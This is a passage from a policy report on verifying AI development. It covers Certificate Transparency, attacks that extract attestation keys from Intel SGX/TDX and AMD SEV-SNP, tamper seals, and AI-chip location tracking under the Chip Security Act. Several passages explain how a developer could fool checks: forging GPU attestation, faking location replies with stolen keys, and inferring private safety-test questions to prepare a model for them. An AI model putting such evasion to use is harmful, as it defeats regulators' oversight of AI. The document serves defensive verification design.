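| 1 January 2015 | Extended-validation certificates, for which the authority also checks the owner's legal identity | Chrome stops showing the owner's name beside the address |
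| 1 June 2016 | New certificates from Symantec | Chrome rejects the certificate |
| 30 April 2018 | All certificates issued after this date by publicly trusted authorities | Chrome blocks the connection, starting with version 68 in July 2018 |

While logging was voluntary, few certificate authorities took part. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications* (2018) finds that when the design came out, the logs held mainly certificates from Google and GoDaddy. Other authorities had reasons not to log certificates, including privacy and keeping business information from competitors.

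Google announced the extended-validation rule in September 2013, but most authorities began adding receipts only in the month before the deadline. To avoid penalising existing customers, Google exempted older certificates that were already in a log. But in August 2015 the internet research company Netcraft reported that many newer certificates failed Chrome's conditions (*Thousands short-changed by EV certificates that don't display correctly in Chrome*). The penalty was mild, a missing name that some visitors may never have noticed.

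This stage soon exposed a serious problem with unauthorised certificates. On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, prepared an extended-validation certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the logs (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 unauthorised test certificates, but Google then found several more in the same logs with "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec audited itself again and reported another 164 certificates for existing domains and 2,458 for domains nobody had registered. Its first investigation had found less than 1% of the total it eventually disclosed. In response, Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

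That rule was the first to block connections, and it caused some problems. Symantec let customers remove parts of a web address from the logged copy of a certificate, an option intended for private internal systems. Several large public websites had selected it by accident, and Chrome rejected their receipts. In the same autumn, a bug in out-of-date copies of Chrome produced false warnings on many sites whose certificates were properly logged.

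Google originally planned to extend the rule to all new certificates in October 2017. After a two-day conference with certificate authorities, log operators and other browser makers, it postponed the deadline by six months, partly to give other browsers time to catch up and companies time to get controls for their internal certificates (Sleevi, 2017, *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*). Blocking began later. *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Chrome and CT Day in London* (O'Brien, 2018) gave 24 July as the approximate date for ordinary users and explained how website owners could test it in the previous version. A US government notice, *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, confirms that enforcement had begun by that day.

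### How much broke, and what nobody noticed

In *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, Stark, Sleevi and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on users. They combined usage statistics from Chrome, which had over two billion installations, with more detailed error reports from people who had agreed to send them. They also used a web crawler's records for three lists of websites, the largest with 1.9 million entries, and read 75 threads in Chrome's help forum.

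In the week ending 1 February 2018, 63.2% of encrypted connections met Chrome's logging conditions, although Chrome required this of only about 15%. Certificate authorities and hosting companies had adopted logging for all their customers at once, so most website owners had to do nothing. Among the 10,000 most popular sites, 54% of those with a valid certificate complied. Where Chrome would have blocked a connection that didn't comply, compliance rounded to 100.0%.

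By early September, after the final stage, Chrome required logging on 42.6% of connections, and 99.5% of these complied. The other 0.5% were about one in every 470 encrypted connections, though many of those would have been for a minor part of a page. The share of full-page certificate warnings caused by logging rules rose from 0.02% to 3.4%. Eight of the ten sites responsible for the most errors belonged to governments, whose certificate authorities had apparently not implemented logging at all. Users clicked through 49% of the logging warnings, compared with 28% of certificate warnings in general. People learn to ignore a mechanism that raises too many false alarms, so the low error rate was essential to the system's security.

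Six of the eight researchers worked at Google, which had a large stake in the result. A more important limitation is that the study measured how often the rule disrupted websites, most of them presumably honest, and could not measure how many false certificates sat unnoticed in the logs.

A case from 2025 shows that this can happen even to experts. Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up websites. The first dates from February 2024, but Cloudflare didn't learn of them until September 2025. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare reports no evidence of misuse and accepts Fina's account that the certificates were for internal testing, though it could not verify that Fina had destroyed the keys.

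Cloudflare operates logs itself and offers customers a monitor, but the monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. It also produced so many alerts about legitimate certificates that staff had not switched it on for all the company's domains. Finding the certificates also took some luck, because Fina could have left them out of the logs. Chrome and Firefox did not accept Fina's certificates anyway, and most programs that use 1.1.1.1 don't require logging.

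### Removing logs that failed

The logs were new too, and many broke the rules. In April 2016 Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, stopped accepting new receipts from a log run by Certly. The next month Google dropped the log run by the certificate authority Izenpe, which had used the same signing key for a test log and so presented two conflicting histories (Sleevi (2016), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*). In 2017 a log run by Venafi published an inconsistent version after an Amazon cloud outage, and an outside researcher's monitoring software detected the inconsistency.

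Logs still fail after years of use. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. He thinks simpler designs would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23, for example by having a log store each certificate before it issues the receipt. One log, Yeti 2022, became unusable because a single bit flipped among 65 million entries, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. In 2020, attackers may have stolen another log's signing key (O'Brien, 2020, *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*).

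Ayer explains in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) why website visitors noticed none of the eight log failures up to then. Each certificate carries receipts from several logs. When one log fails, Chrome stops relying on it for new certificates but still counts its old receipts towards the required number, as long as at least one receipt comes from a log in good standing. But Stark and colleagues calculated that if one particular pair of logs had failed together in February 2018, 458 of the 10,000 most popular sites would still have needed new certificates or receipts.

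Chrome also put every new log through a trial period before counting its receipts, which was a form of shadow running. Cloudflare's engineers found two faults in their new logs during development and this trial. After one of these faults, they wrote a second, independent version of the software and compared the results of both versions before publishing anything.

### What AI checks could copy

Google could measure errors before it enforced anything, because every copy of Chrome already received the certificates and could report whether they had valid receipts. In mid-2017 a company with many websites began sending receipts from a log so new that many copies of Chrome didn't recognise it. Google saw the problem in its statistics, but visitors saw no warnings because Chrome did not yet require logging for those sites. An AI regulator has no comparable instrument inside data centres, so it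 would first need the operators' consent, or a law, to install sensors or network taps. It could then count false alarms for as long as it liked before penalising anyone.

Starting with one class is easier to imitate. A regulator could begin with the largest data centres, with newly sold chips, or with a company that has already broken a rule, as Google did with Symantec. But Google could exempt old certificates with little risk because they expired within a few years. Chips have no expiry date, so someone could use an exempted stock for forbidden training long after the rule took effect.

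Regulators can drop a faulty component only if they have a backup. The overlapping layers that Baker and colleagues recommend would provide some backups, as would having two independent laboratories repeat the same sample of computations. Hardware attestation is harder to back up because it often depends on keys from a single manufacturer. A regulator that stopped trusting those keys might have no replacement for them on chips already installed.

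Certificate Transparency also had an advantage that staging can't provide. A false certificate is useless until an attacker shows it to a browser, which can then refuse it. A company that trains a forbidden model in secret doesn't have to show it to anyone. Logs of declared workloads would therefore miss undeclared ones, the same gap that inspectors met in Iraq. The closest AI equivalent to the browser's refusal would come when a developer needs something from others, such as when it buys chips or sells access to a model through a cloud company.

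Website owners who read the logs can spot certificates they didn't request, and they have good reason to object to them. No outsider has a similar list of an AI company's computations, and the company would want to keep its records secret. Google refused to let certificate authorities hide web addresses in the logs, because attackers could have used the same option. AI verification will probably have to allow some concealment, which leaves fewer people able to spot a false entry.

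Even with these advantages, seven years passed between the DigiNotar break-in and Chrome's general rule. Firefox followed on desktop computers only in February 2025, and on Android with version 145, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026). Google could set its deadlines alone and move them when others weren't ready. States that introduce an AI agreement in stages would have to settle beforehand who may postpone the next step. Otherwise, any party that dislikes the checks could keep them in their trial phase indefinitely.

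## Trusted hardware: attestation that was relied on and then broken

Commercial use has already given attestation a long, unplanned trial. Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the best-studied attestation system, in 2015. Companies relied on its signed reports to protect film-decryption keys and private financial transactions on computers they did not control. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly extracted the secret keys behind those reports, at first with software alone and more recently with equipment costing as little as $50.

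### How attestation works

Suppose a checker wants evidence that a computer in someone else's building is running an approved program. With SGX, the program runs in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor encrypts and that the computer's owner should be unable to read or change. van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX, describe the original process, which has four main steps:

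1. Intel fixes a secret in each processor at manufacture, and no software can read it directly. When the owner first sets up SGX, Intel's server also issues an attestation key, which the machine stores in encrypted form.
2. As the program loads, the processor computes a hash of its code and starting data, called the measurement.
3. The processor puts the measurement in a report. A special enclave written by Intel, the quoting enclave, signs the report with the attestation key.
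4. The checker forwards the signed report to Intel's online service, which confirms that the signature came from a genuine Intel chip and returns a status showing whether the machine has the necessary security fixes. The checker then compares the measurement with that of the approved program.

A valid attestation report shows which program started in the enclave, but not what the rest of the computer or other computers in the building are doing.

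Attestation depends on the attestation key staying secret. Anyone who extracts a key can write software that imitates an enclave, insert whatever measurement the checker expects, and sign the result. Intel's service will confirm it, because the signature is real. The original SGX design made this worse by protecting owners' privacy with a group signature, which proves that some genuine machine signed the report without revealing which one. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) points out that any number of imitations can therefore use a single leaked key until Intel revokes it, and that the checker can't tell them from real machines.

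### Attacks with software alone

Intel's documentation stated that nothing outside an enclave could read its memory. In 2018 Van Bulck's team disproved this with an attack called Foreshadow, which exploited the way Intel processors run instructions ahead of time to avoid waiting. The attack required no special equipment and no bug in the targeted program. The team extracted the attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave and used it to forge attestation reports. According to the paper, *Foreshadow*, the extracted keys affected millions of devices.

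Intel issued a fix, but in 2020 *SGAxe* described how to obtain an attestation key again, this time through a different flaw. The paper examined the consequences for two proposed uses of SGX, in the messaging app Signal and in Town Crier, a service that supplies outside data to blockchains.

Each repair took time to reach users. Intel writes a correction to the processor's internal instructions, computer manufacturers test and distribute it, and owners install it, often by hand. Van Schaik and colleagues analysed about 173,000 such corrections in updates from six manufacturers. For six well-known SGX flaws, HP typically released a fix 25 days after the flaw was published, and Lenovo 125 days after. The median across the manufacturers was 52 days. Some products may never have received a fix.

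During those weeks, a company relying on SGX had to either turn away honest customers or accept machines with a known vulnerability. CyberLink, whose PowerDVD program was the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC, chose to accept computers that Intel's attestation service had correctly marked as out of date. Van Schaik and colleagues used Foreshadow to extract the attestation key from one such computer. They then ran an imitation enclave, and CyberLink's server sent it the keys for decrypting discs.

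For Secret Network, the attestation status itself was wrong. Secret is a blockchain, a transaction record kept jointly by many computers, that uses SGX to keep users' dealings private. Every participating machine held the same master key in an enclave, and a new machine received a copy once it passed attestation. On 9 August 2022, researchers published ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that exposed enclave secrets. Intel had known about the flaw since December 2021, but planned for its service to keep treating unpatched machines as trusted until March 2023, to give manufacturers time to update them.

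Van Schaik and colleagues bought a vulnerable server, joined the Secret network by following its public instructions and extracted the master key. They could have used the key to decrypt every private transaction since the network began, but they tested it only on their own transactions. Secret closed registration on 4 October, three days after they had confirmed the problem. Intel then moved its date forward to 29 November for some machines, and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

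Someone else may have taken the key earlier. The researchers' website, *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, reports an estimate by Secret's developers that 4% of the machines registered before the closure were potentially vulnerable. That figure leaves out attackers who took care to hide. Nobody can make the old transactions private again. Secret's design did limit the damage, because a break in SGX could expose users' data but would not let anyone steal funds or create new tokens.

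### Attacks on the memory bus

Intel could usually fix the software flaws with an update, but the attacks of 2025 exploited a design decision. Van Bulck and colleagues had described early SGX as resistant to probes on the memory bus, the wiring between a processor and its memory chips. Later, Intel brought SGX to large servers and raised the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a summary of one of the attacks, Intel did this by adopting a simpler form of encryption and giving up the checks that detected altered or replayed data. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine instead of a single program, also lacked full protection against someone with access to the wiring.

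In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks, each using a small device fitted between the processor and memory. The costs of the first two come from The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven, a Belgian university whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, gives a similar figure for it. The cost of the third comes from Chuang and colleagues.

| Attack | What the researchers obtained | Equipment cost | What depended on the guarantee |
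|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | The ability to read and alter memory that SGX protects; it also breaks SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Confidential cloud work on servers with DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | An SGX attestation key from a DDR4 server | About $1,000 | The Phala, Secret, Crust and IntegriTEE blockchain networks |
| TEE.fail | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX on servers with newer DDR5 memory; signing keys from a program under SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | BuilderNet, applications built with Phala's dstack toolkit, and Secret |

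SecurityWeek reports that the WireTap team extracted the key in less than 45 minutes once the device was in place. The machine in the TEE.fail attack had every available fix and the best possible attestation status, so a checker following Intel's guidance exactly would have accepted the forged attestations. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain system, handles millions of dollars a month. Chuang and colleagues found that a dishonest BuilderNet operator could see users' pending trades and profit by trading first, without being detected.

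Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such attacks at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues cut this to about $1,000 or less by buying second-hand, and they consider the attack within reach of hobbyists. Secret was again among the victims, three years after its first breach, because it still kept its master key in SGX.

Most AI training uses graphics processors (GPUs), so TEE.fail's effect on Nvidia matters more for AI verification than its effect on blockchains. TEE.fail bypassed the GPUs' own attestation by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer, which didn't require a secret key from an Nvidia chip. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's check while running with no hardware protection.

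The trick worked because a complete check combines separate evidence from the processor and the GPU, and each maker's service verifies its own part, according to Intel's documentation for its attestation service. Protected software on the processor has to establish that both parts belong to the same job. An attacker who can forge the processor's evidence can apparently use GPU evidence from anywhere. An AI company could use this to show a regulator a valid report from one GPU while running forbidden work on others.

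Researchers have since found another weakness that doesn't require anyone to open the computer. In April 2026 a team from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google showed that a malicious cloud company could infer private data from virtual machines under TDX by watching their use of shared parts of the processor. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel replies that programmers can prevent this by following its software-writing advice. The attack threatens secrecy but does not by itself forge reports. However, some proposed AI checks depend on secrecy, including the kind tried by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, who ran private safety tests on a private model. A company that could infer the test questions could prepare its model for them.

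### Who the hardware is meant to keep out

Intel and AMD did not dispute that the memory-bus attacks worked. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption does not protect against attackers with direct access to the hardware, and that it had published this limit in 2021. It therefore did not plan to list the attacks in the standard public register of security flaws. A day later, Intel (2025) took the same position on TEE.fail. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also treated physical attacks as out of scope and announced no plans for a fix.

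Intel's recent server processors have an optional mode that detects altered memory, which gives some extra protection against attacks such as Battering RAM. But Intel told the TEE.fail team that it could not change the encryption in existing processors through an update. Chuang and colleagues expect the weakness to remain for the foreseeable future.

Intel's reply is reasonable for the customers it had in mind. A hospital that rents cloud servers mostly worries about hackers and other tenants. The cloud company guards the building, and it would lose a lot of business if its technicians tampered with the machines. Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to know how well the machine is physically protected.

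Chuang and colleagues object that many services adopted trusted hardware so that they wouldn't have to trust the machine's owner. Several blockchain networks let anyone join with a computer kept anywhere, as long as it passed attestation. These networks relied on a protection that Intel had said in print it did not offer. They were confident partly because they believed attacks were impractical. Secret's documentation, for example, described most attacks on trusted hardware as theoretical and confined to research laboratories.

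AI verification resembles the blockchain case much more than the hospital case. The operator owns the data centre or has close dealings with whoever does, employs the technicians, and can work on a server for months before presenting it to the checker. A company whose data centre costs billions can easily afford a thousand dollars of equipment. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes from a workshop of hardware, AI and policy researchers that chips used for AI governance will need protection against physical attack by well-funded opponents, possibly including states. Today's products don't provide that protection, according to their makers. A regulator that relied on them against a data-centre owner would repeat the blockchain networks' mistake with more at stake.

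After TEE.fail, some blockchain services began to check that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or to accept only listed processors in places they consider safe. This could help with AI when a developer rents its chips from an independent cloud company, because the developer can't open the servers. It helps much less when the developer owns the data centre, or when the cloud company would lose its largest customer by reporting a violation. A location report signed by the chip would not be enough proof either, because someone with a stolen key might forge that too.

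### What a pilot would have caught

SGX had been on sale for about three years when Foreshadow appeared. Businesses and customers had used it on a very large scale without discovering that its keys could leak. A short pilot with cooperative operators would not have revealed this either, and even the organisers of a decade-long one could have counted no missed violations, because a forged report looks exactly like a genuine one.

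Ordinary use does reveal other problems. Van Schaik and colleagues used public downloads to measure delays in security fixes, without breaking into anything. In a pilot at a few dozen data centres, the checker would soon have seen how many honest machines failed attestation after each new flaw, how long they kept failing, and how strongly operators pressed for exceptions. Before any licence or sale depended on attestation, it could then have decided how long a grace period to allow, if any. CyberLink and Intel each made that choice after customers already had their products, and both favoured keeping machines in service.

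Finding a flaw like Foreshadow takes skilled people who are trying to break the system, but not necessarily much money. The main researchers in this case were academics. An equally skilled red team might have found Foreshadow before companies relied on SGX, but nobody can say how long that would have taken. Intel knew the design far better than any outsider and evidently had not found the flaw in time.

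The memory-bus weakness was easier to anticipate. Researchers had demonstrated an attack of this type in 2020, and Intel described the limits of its server encryption the next year. A red team with a modest budget and permission to open the computer would probably have succeeded, but one that accepted the manufacturer's threat model (its list of the attackers the product is supposed to resist) would have been forbidden to try and would have reported no problem. For AI pilots, the checker should therefore write the red team's rules, starting from what a dishonest operator could do. Reading the manufacturer's exclusions first would take almost no effort, and in this case it would have been enough to rule out SGX for machines held by people with a reason to cheat.

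The red team's results will also go out of date. Chuang and colleagues broke the security of recent server processors from Intel and AMD, including an AMD generation with a new defence against an earlier class of attack. Each new generation of chips may remove old weaknesses and add others, as happened when Intel moved SGX to servers, so somebody has to try attacking each one.

The alternative is to discover flaws after installation, which could be very expensive for AI chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) cites an estimate that meters built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. If an update couldn't fix a flaw in such a meter, replacing the meter could take about as long again. Ansari reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties, such as these meters,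 are the least mature.

### Making tampering visible

Ansari thinks that AI governance should not wait for hardware that nobody can break. He proposes the standard that nuclear inspectors use, which is evidence of tampering. A tamper-evident device may let an intruder in, but it leaves a mark that the intruder can't easily remove. For example, a determined person can cut one of the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals in seconds, but the next inspector to visit will see that it was cut.

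In a data centre, this would mean sealed enclosures around the servers, perhaps with cameras, and inspectors who return at unpredictable times. An operator could still extract a key in under an hour, but would leave a broken seal for the inspector to find. The checker could then revoke the key and demand an explanation.

Inspecting servers for broken seals works much better when each attestation signature identifies the machine that made it. Suppose inspectors examine a random 5% of the servers and always recognise a broken seal. If signatures are anonymous within a group, as in early SGX, an operator needs to open only one server to forge reports for all the others, and the inspectors have a 5% chance of choosing it. If each signature identifies its machine, and the checker accepts reports only from machines on a list, the operator has to open every server whose work it wants to hide. With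 100 opened servers, the chance that the inspectors choose at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. Intel's newer scheme lets owners identify their machines by certificate. AI checks should probably require this identification, since a data centre has much less claim to anonymity than a private person with a laptop.

Seals have weaknesses too. A state's laboratories might learn to open an enclosure and restore it perfectly. An operator could also install a device before inspectors attach the seal, and testing the server's behaviour might not expose it. The Battering RAM device, according to its makers, can pass as ordinary hardware until someone flips a switch (The Hacker News, 2025). Inspectors would need to look inside the servers before sealing them, or watch their assembly. Seals also don't stop attacks like Foreshadow and TDXRay, which don't require opening the case. Countering those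 takes prompt security fixes and more careful software, or methods such as cryptographic proofs that don't depend on a secret inside the chip.

The standard is easier to defend for some opponents than others. Ansari distinguishes between companies, well-funded non-state groups, and states. A company's executives could face prosecution under domestic law over a broken seal, so the company may well decide that the risk is too high. A government that has already decided to leave an agreement may not care who sees the damage, but the other parties would still learn of the breach early enough to respond.

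Maintenance may be the largest everyday difficulty. Technicians in big data centres open servers to replace failed parts, and each of these legitimate repairs would break a seal. If inspectors had to attend every repair, costs would rise and the operator's work would slow down. If the operator could break seals and file a note afterwards, a dishonest one would disguise tampering as repairs. A pilot in a few working data centres could measure within months how often repairs break seals and whether cameras or a trusted repair crew could replace an inspector.

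## Tracking where AI chips are

A seal on a server is useful only if an inspector can find the server. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of them past the controls. Congress is close to passing a bill that would require a way to verify where exported chips are, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has announced that some customers must use its tracking software. The most promising method measures how quickly a chip responds to a signal. Its weaknesses are fairly well understood in theory, but neither the bill nor Nvidia's announcement provides for a trial to find out how often smugglers would evade it.

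### How many chips smugglers move

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill before Congress, cites an estimate of 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, for 2024 alone. Specialists at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had expected far fewer. CNAS (2023) forecast that smugglers linked to China could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried, and hoped that enforcement could hold the number to tens or hundreds.

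All these figures are rough. Criminal cases and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum, and researchers build statistical models to estimate the rest. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whom Tavenner interviewed, points out that the estimated total depends heavily on the share of smuggling that stays hidden. The true total is twice the known amount if that share is 50%, and ten times the known amount if it is 90%.

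The way companies sell chips makes smuggling easier. Most chips are made outside the United States, and a chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace three likely routes, which include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. It also examines who owns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that imported $4.6 billion of chips and is under investigation in the United States. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that Nvidia was still looking into it (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He conceded at the hearing that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman and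 Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, uses trade data, intelligence, industry tips and visits to buyers abroad to look for diverted chips. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These methods catch smugglers, but Feldgoise thinks they are not keeping up.

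### What a fast reply proves

Signal timing works because nothing travels faster than light. The checker sets up trusted computers, called landmark servers, at known places. A landmark sends the chip a question, the chip returns an answer signed with its identifying key, and the landmark records how long the exchange took. If the round trip takes time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip is at most *vt*/2 away.

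Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 km of the server. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 200 km. The larger figure is safer to enforce because part of the route might run over a radio link, where signals travel almost as fast as light in a vacuum. The measured round trip also includes any time the chip spends preparing its answer, and each extra tenth of a millisecond adds about 10 km to the fibre figure.

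Suppose a company declares that its chips are in southern Malaysia, just across the water from a landmark in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so even at the speed of light, a signal would need about 13 milliseconds for the round trip. A reply in 5 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, and the checker doesn't need to know anything about the cables in between. The reply has to be faster when the chips are near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive the reply in under a millisecond to confirm that the chip was still in Vietnam.

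A slow reply is ambiguous, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Repeating the test helps because congestion can only add time, so the checker can use the fastest of many replies. If half of all attempts meet congestion at random, the chance that ten in a row do is about one in a thousand. Repetition does not help if the cable always takes a long detour, because the detour delays every reply. The same kind of shared error made Soviet nuclear tests look too large, and the remedy in both cases is to calibrate the method at each site.

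Timing checks are much better at confirming that an honest operator's chips are in the right country than at proving that a missing chip is in China. A smuggler can keep the chip off the internet. The checker then receives no answer, as it would if the chip had failed, was in storage or was behind a badly configured firewall, so someone has to investigate the cause.

A smuggler might try to fake the chip's response. Relaying the landmark's query to a chip in China would add a detectable delay. But a smuggler who had extracted the chip's attestation key could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to respond using that key, without the delay. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips, though only in small-scale tests.

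Even a genuine reply gives only a rough location. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to a press report relayed in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart, so an operator could move chips from an approved building to an unapproved one nearby without detection. The reply also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent a Malaysian data centre over the internet while every chip stays where the exporter declared it.

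### CSET's comparison of methods

In October 2026 Feldgoise and his colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published *Tracking AI Chips*, the most systematic comparison so far. They reviewed five categories of method:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the data centre
- inspections by mail
- inspections by video
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and signal timing

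Of the methods assessed, only physical inspections and signal timing were judged verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The others all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. For example, an operator can feed forged satellite signals to a positioning receiver, and the person filming a video tour can choose what to show.

The researchers compared the two methods that qualified by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to find. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of the scenarios. He still considers inspections a useful supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result.

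So many scenarios are good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one guess about wages or server prices, but much weaker evidence about detection. A simulation has to assume how often smugglers will extract keys, unplug chips or bribe an inspector, and nobody has yet measured those rates in the field. If every scenario underestimated one kind of evasion, running ten million of them would not correct the mistake. Feldgoise expects timing to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but he calls the amount of smuggling it would deter unknowable and its limitations serious.

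A method that only has to produce leads can meet a lower standard. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that a check is still worth having as an extra layer of defence even if smugglers can sometimes defeat it. If the check misses a chip, investigators are no worse off than before, provided they keep up their other work. CSET advises BIS to let companies begin with any method that meets the four criteria.

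### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool of this type, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as software that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres. The software is free, and its use was optional for the first year. It estimates location from signal delay and data the servers report, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

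On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia describes the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites in person.

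Nvidia has not given a starting date, listed the chip models covered or explained what will happen to a cloud company that refuses. Nor has it disclosed how many chips it has sold to such companies, so outsiders cannot work out what share the 100,000 represent. Smugglers are thought to have moved between four and five times that number in two years. Voltgrid News relays a report that the attestation behind the tool works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older chips such as the H100 and H200, which are still valuable for AI, would need some other check.

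Those 100,000 chips are also unrepresentative. Until now, customers have chosen whether to install the software, and a customer planning to send its servers to China had good reason not to. The new requirement should produce a more useful sample because it will cover some companies that would rather not take part.

### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced its tool voluntarily and can withdraw it, and other chip designers don't have to copy it. The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification compulsory for exports. The bill's sponsor proposed its most detailed recent version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. The Secretary of Commerce would have to require every advanced AI chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether the chip has been illegally diverted.

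The term includes signal timing, periodic audits at the buyer's site, and regular confirmation by a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips. The Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and companies. The text does not require the Secretary to demand a remote "kill switch" or physical changes to the hardware, and it does not apply to chips inside the United States.

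| Time after the bill becomes law | What the Commerce Department must or may do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Begin assessing possible mechanisms, their costs and how well they would detect smuggling, in consultation with industry and outside experts |
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish draft rules |
| 1 year | Publish the final rule and require mechanisms on exported chips |
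| 2 years, then every year for three years | Assess possible improvements, including how open the methods are to tampering and what it would cost to defeat them at scale |
| Up to 2 years after that assessment | If it sees fit, require improved mechanisms |

The first assessment is a study, with consultation but no trial. The Secretary must recommend mechanisms that "effectively detect diversion", but the timetable doesn't require anyone to test them in the field. Even more strangely, the estimate of what it would cost smugglers to defeat the mechanisms at scale is due a year after the mechanisms become compulsory. Commerce could commission such work earlier under its general duty to assess, and it would be sensible to do so. But a department with seven months to produce a report will probably do little beyond what the law lists.

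The report due at 210 days may recommend relaxing export controls for chips that carry the mechanisms. A method for generating leads would then become a reason to sell chips to places that cannot buy them now. If the method missed a violation, the harm could be greater, because more chips would be abroad and investigators would have less reason to look for them. Commerce could reasonably use an untested method to tighten enforcement, but it should want evidence from a trial before relying on one to loosen a control.

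The Act also depends on somebody reporting what the mechanism finds. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version a House committee approved in March. In that version, the final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden places. In Huizenga's June text, the rule "may include" such a duty. Without that duty, a company could receive a suspicious result and not report it.

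Rehman, who describes her post as a layperson's reading, is more worried about delay. The original bill, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, required location verification within 180 days. The new text allows a year, and Rehman calculates that improved mechanisms might not be required until about four years after enactment. She also objects that inspections need only be "periodic", because an operator who knows the date can move evidence beforehand. Unannounced visits would take no longer to arrange than scheduled ones.

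### Supporters and critics

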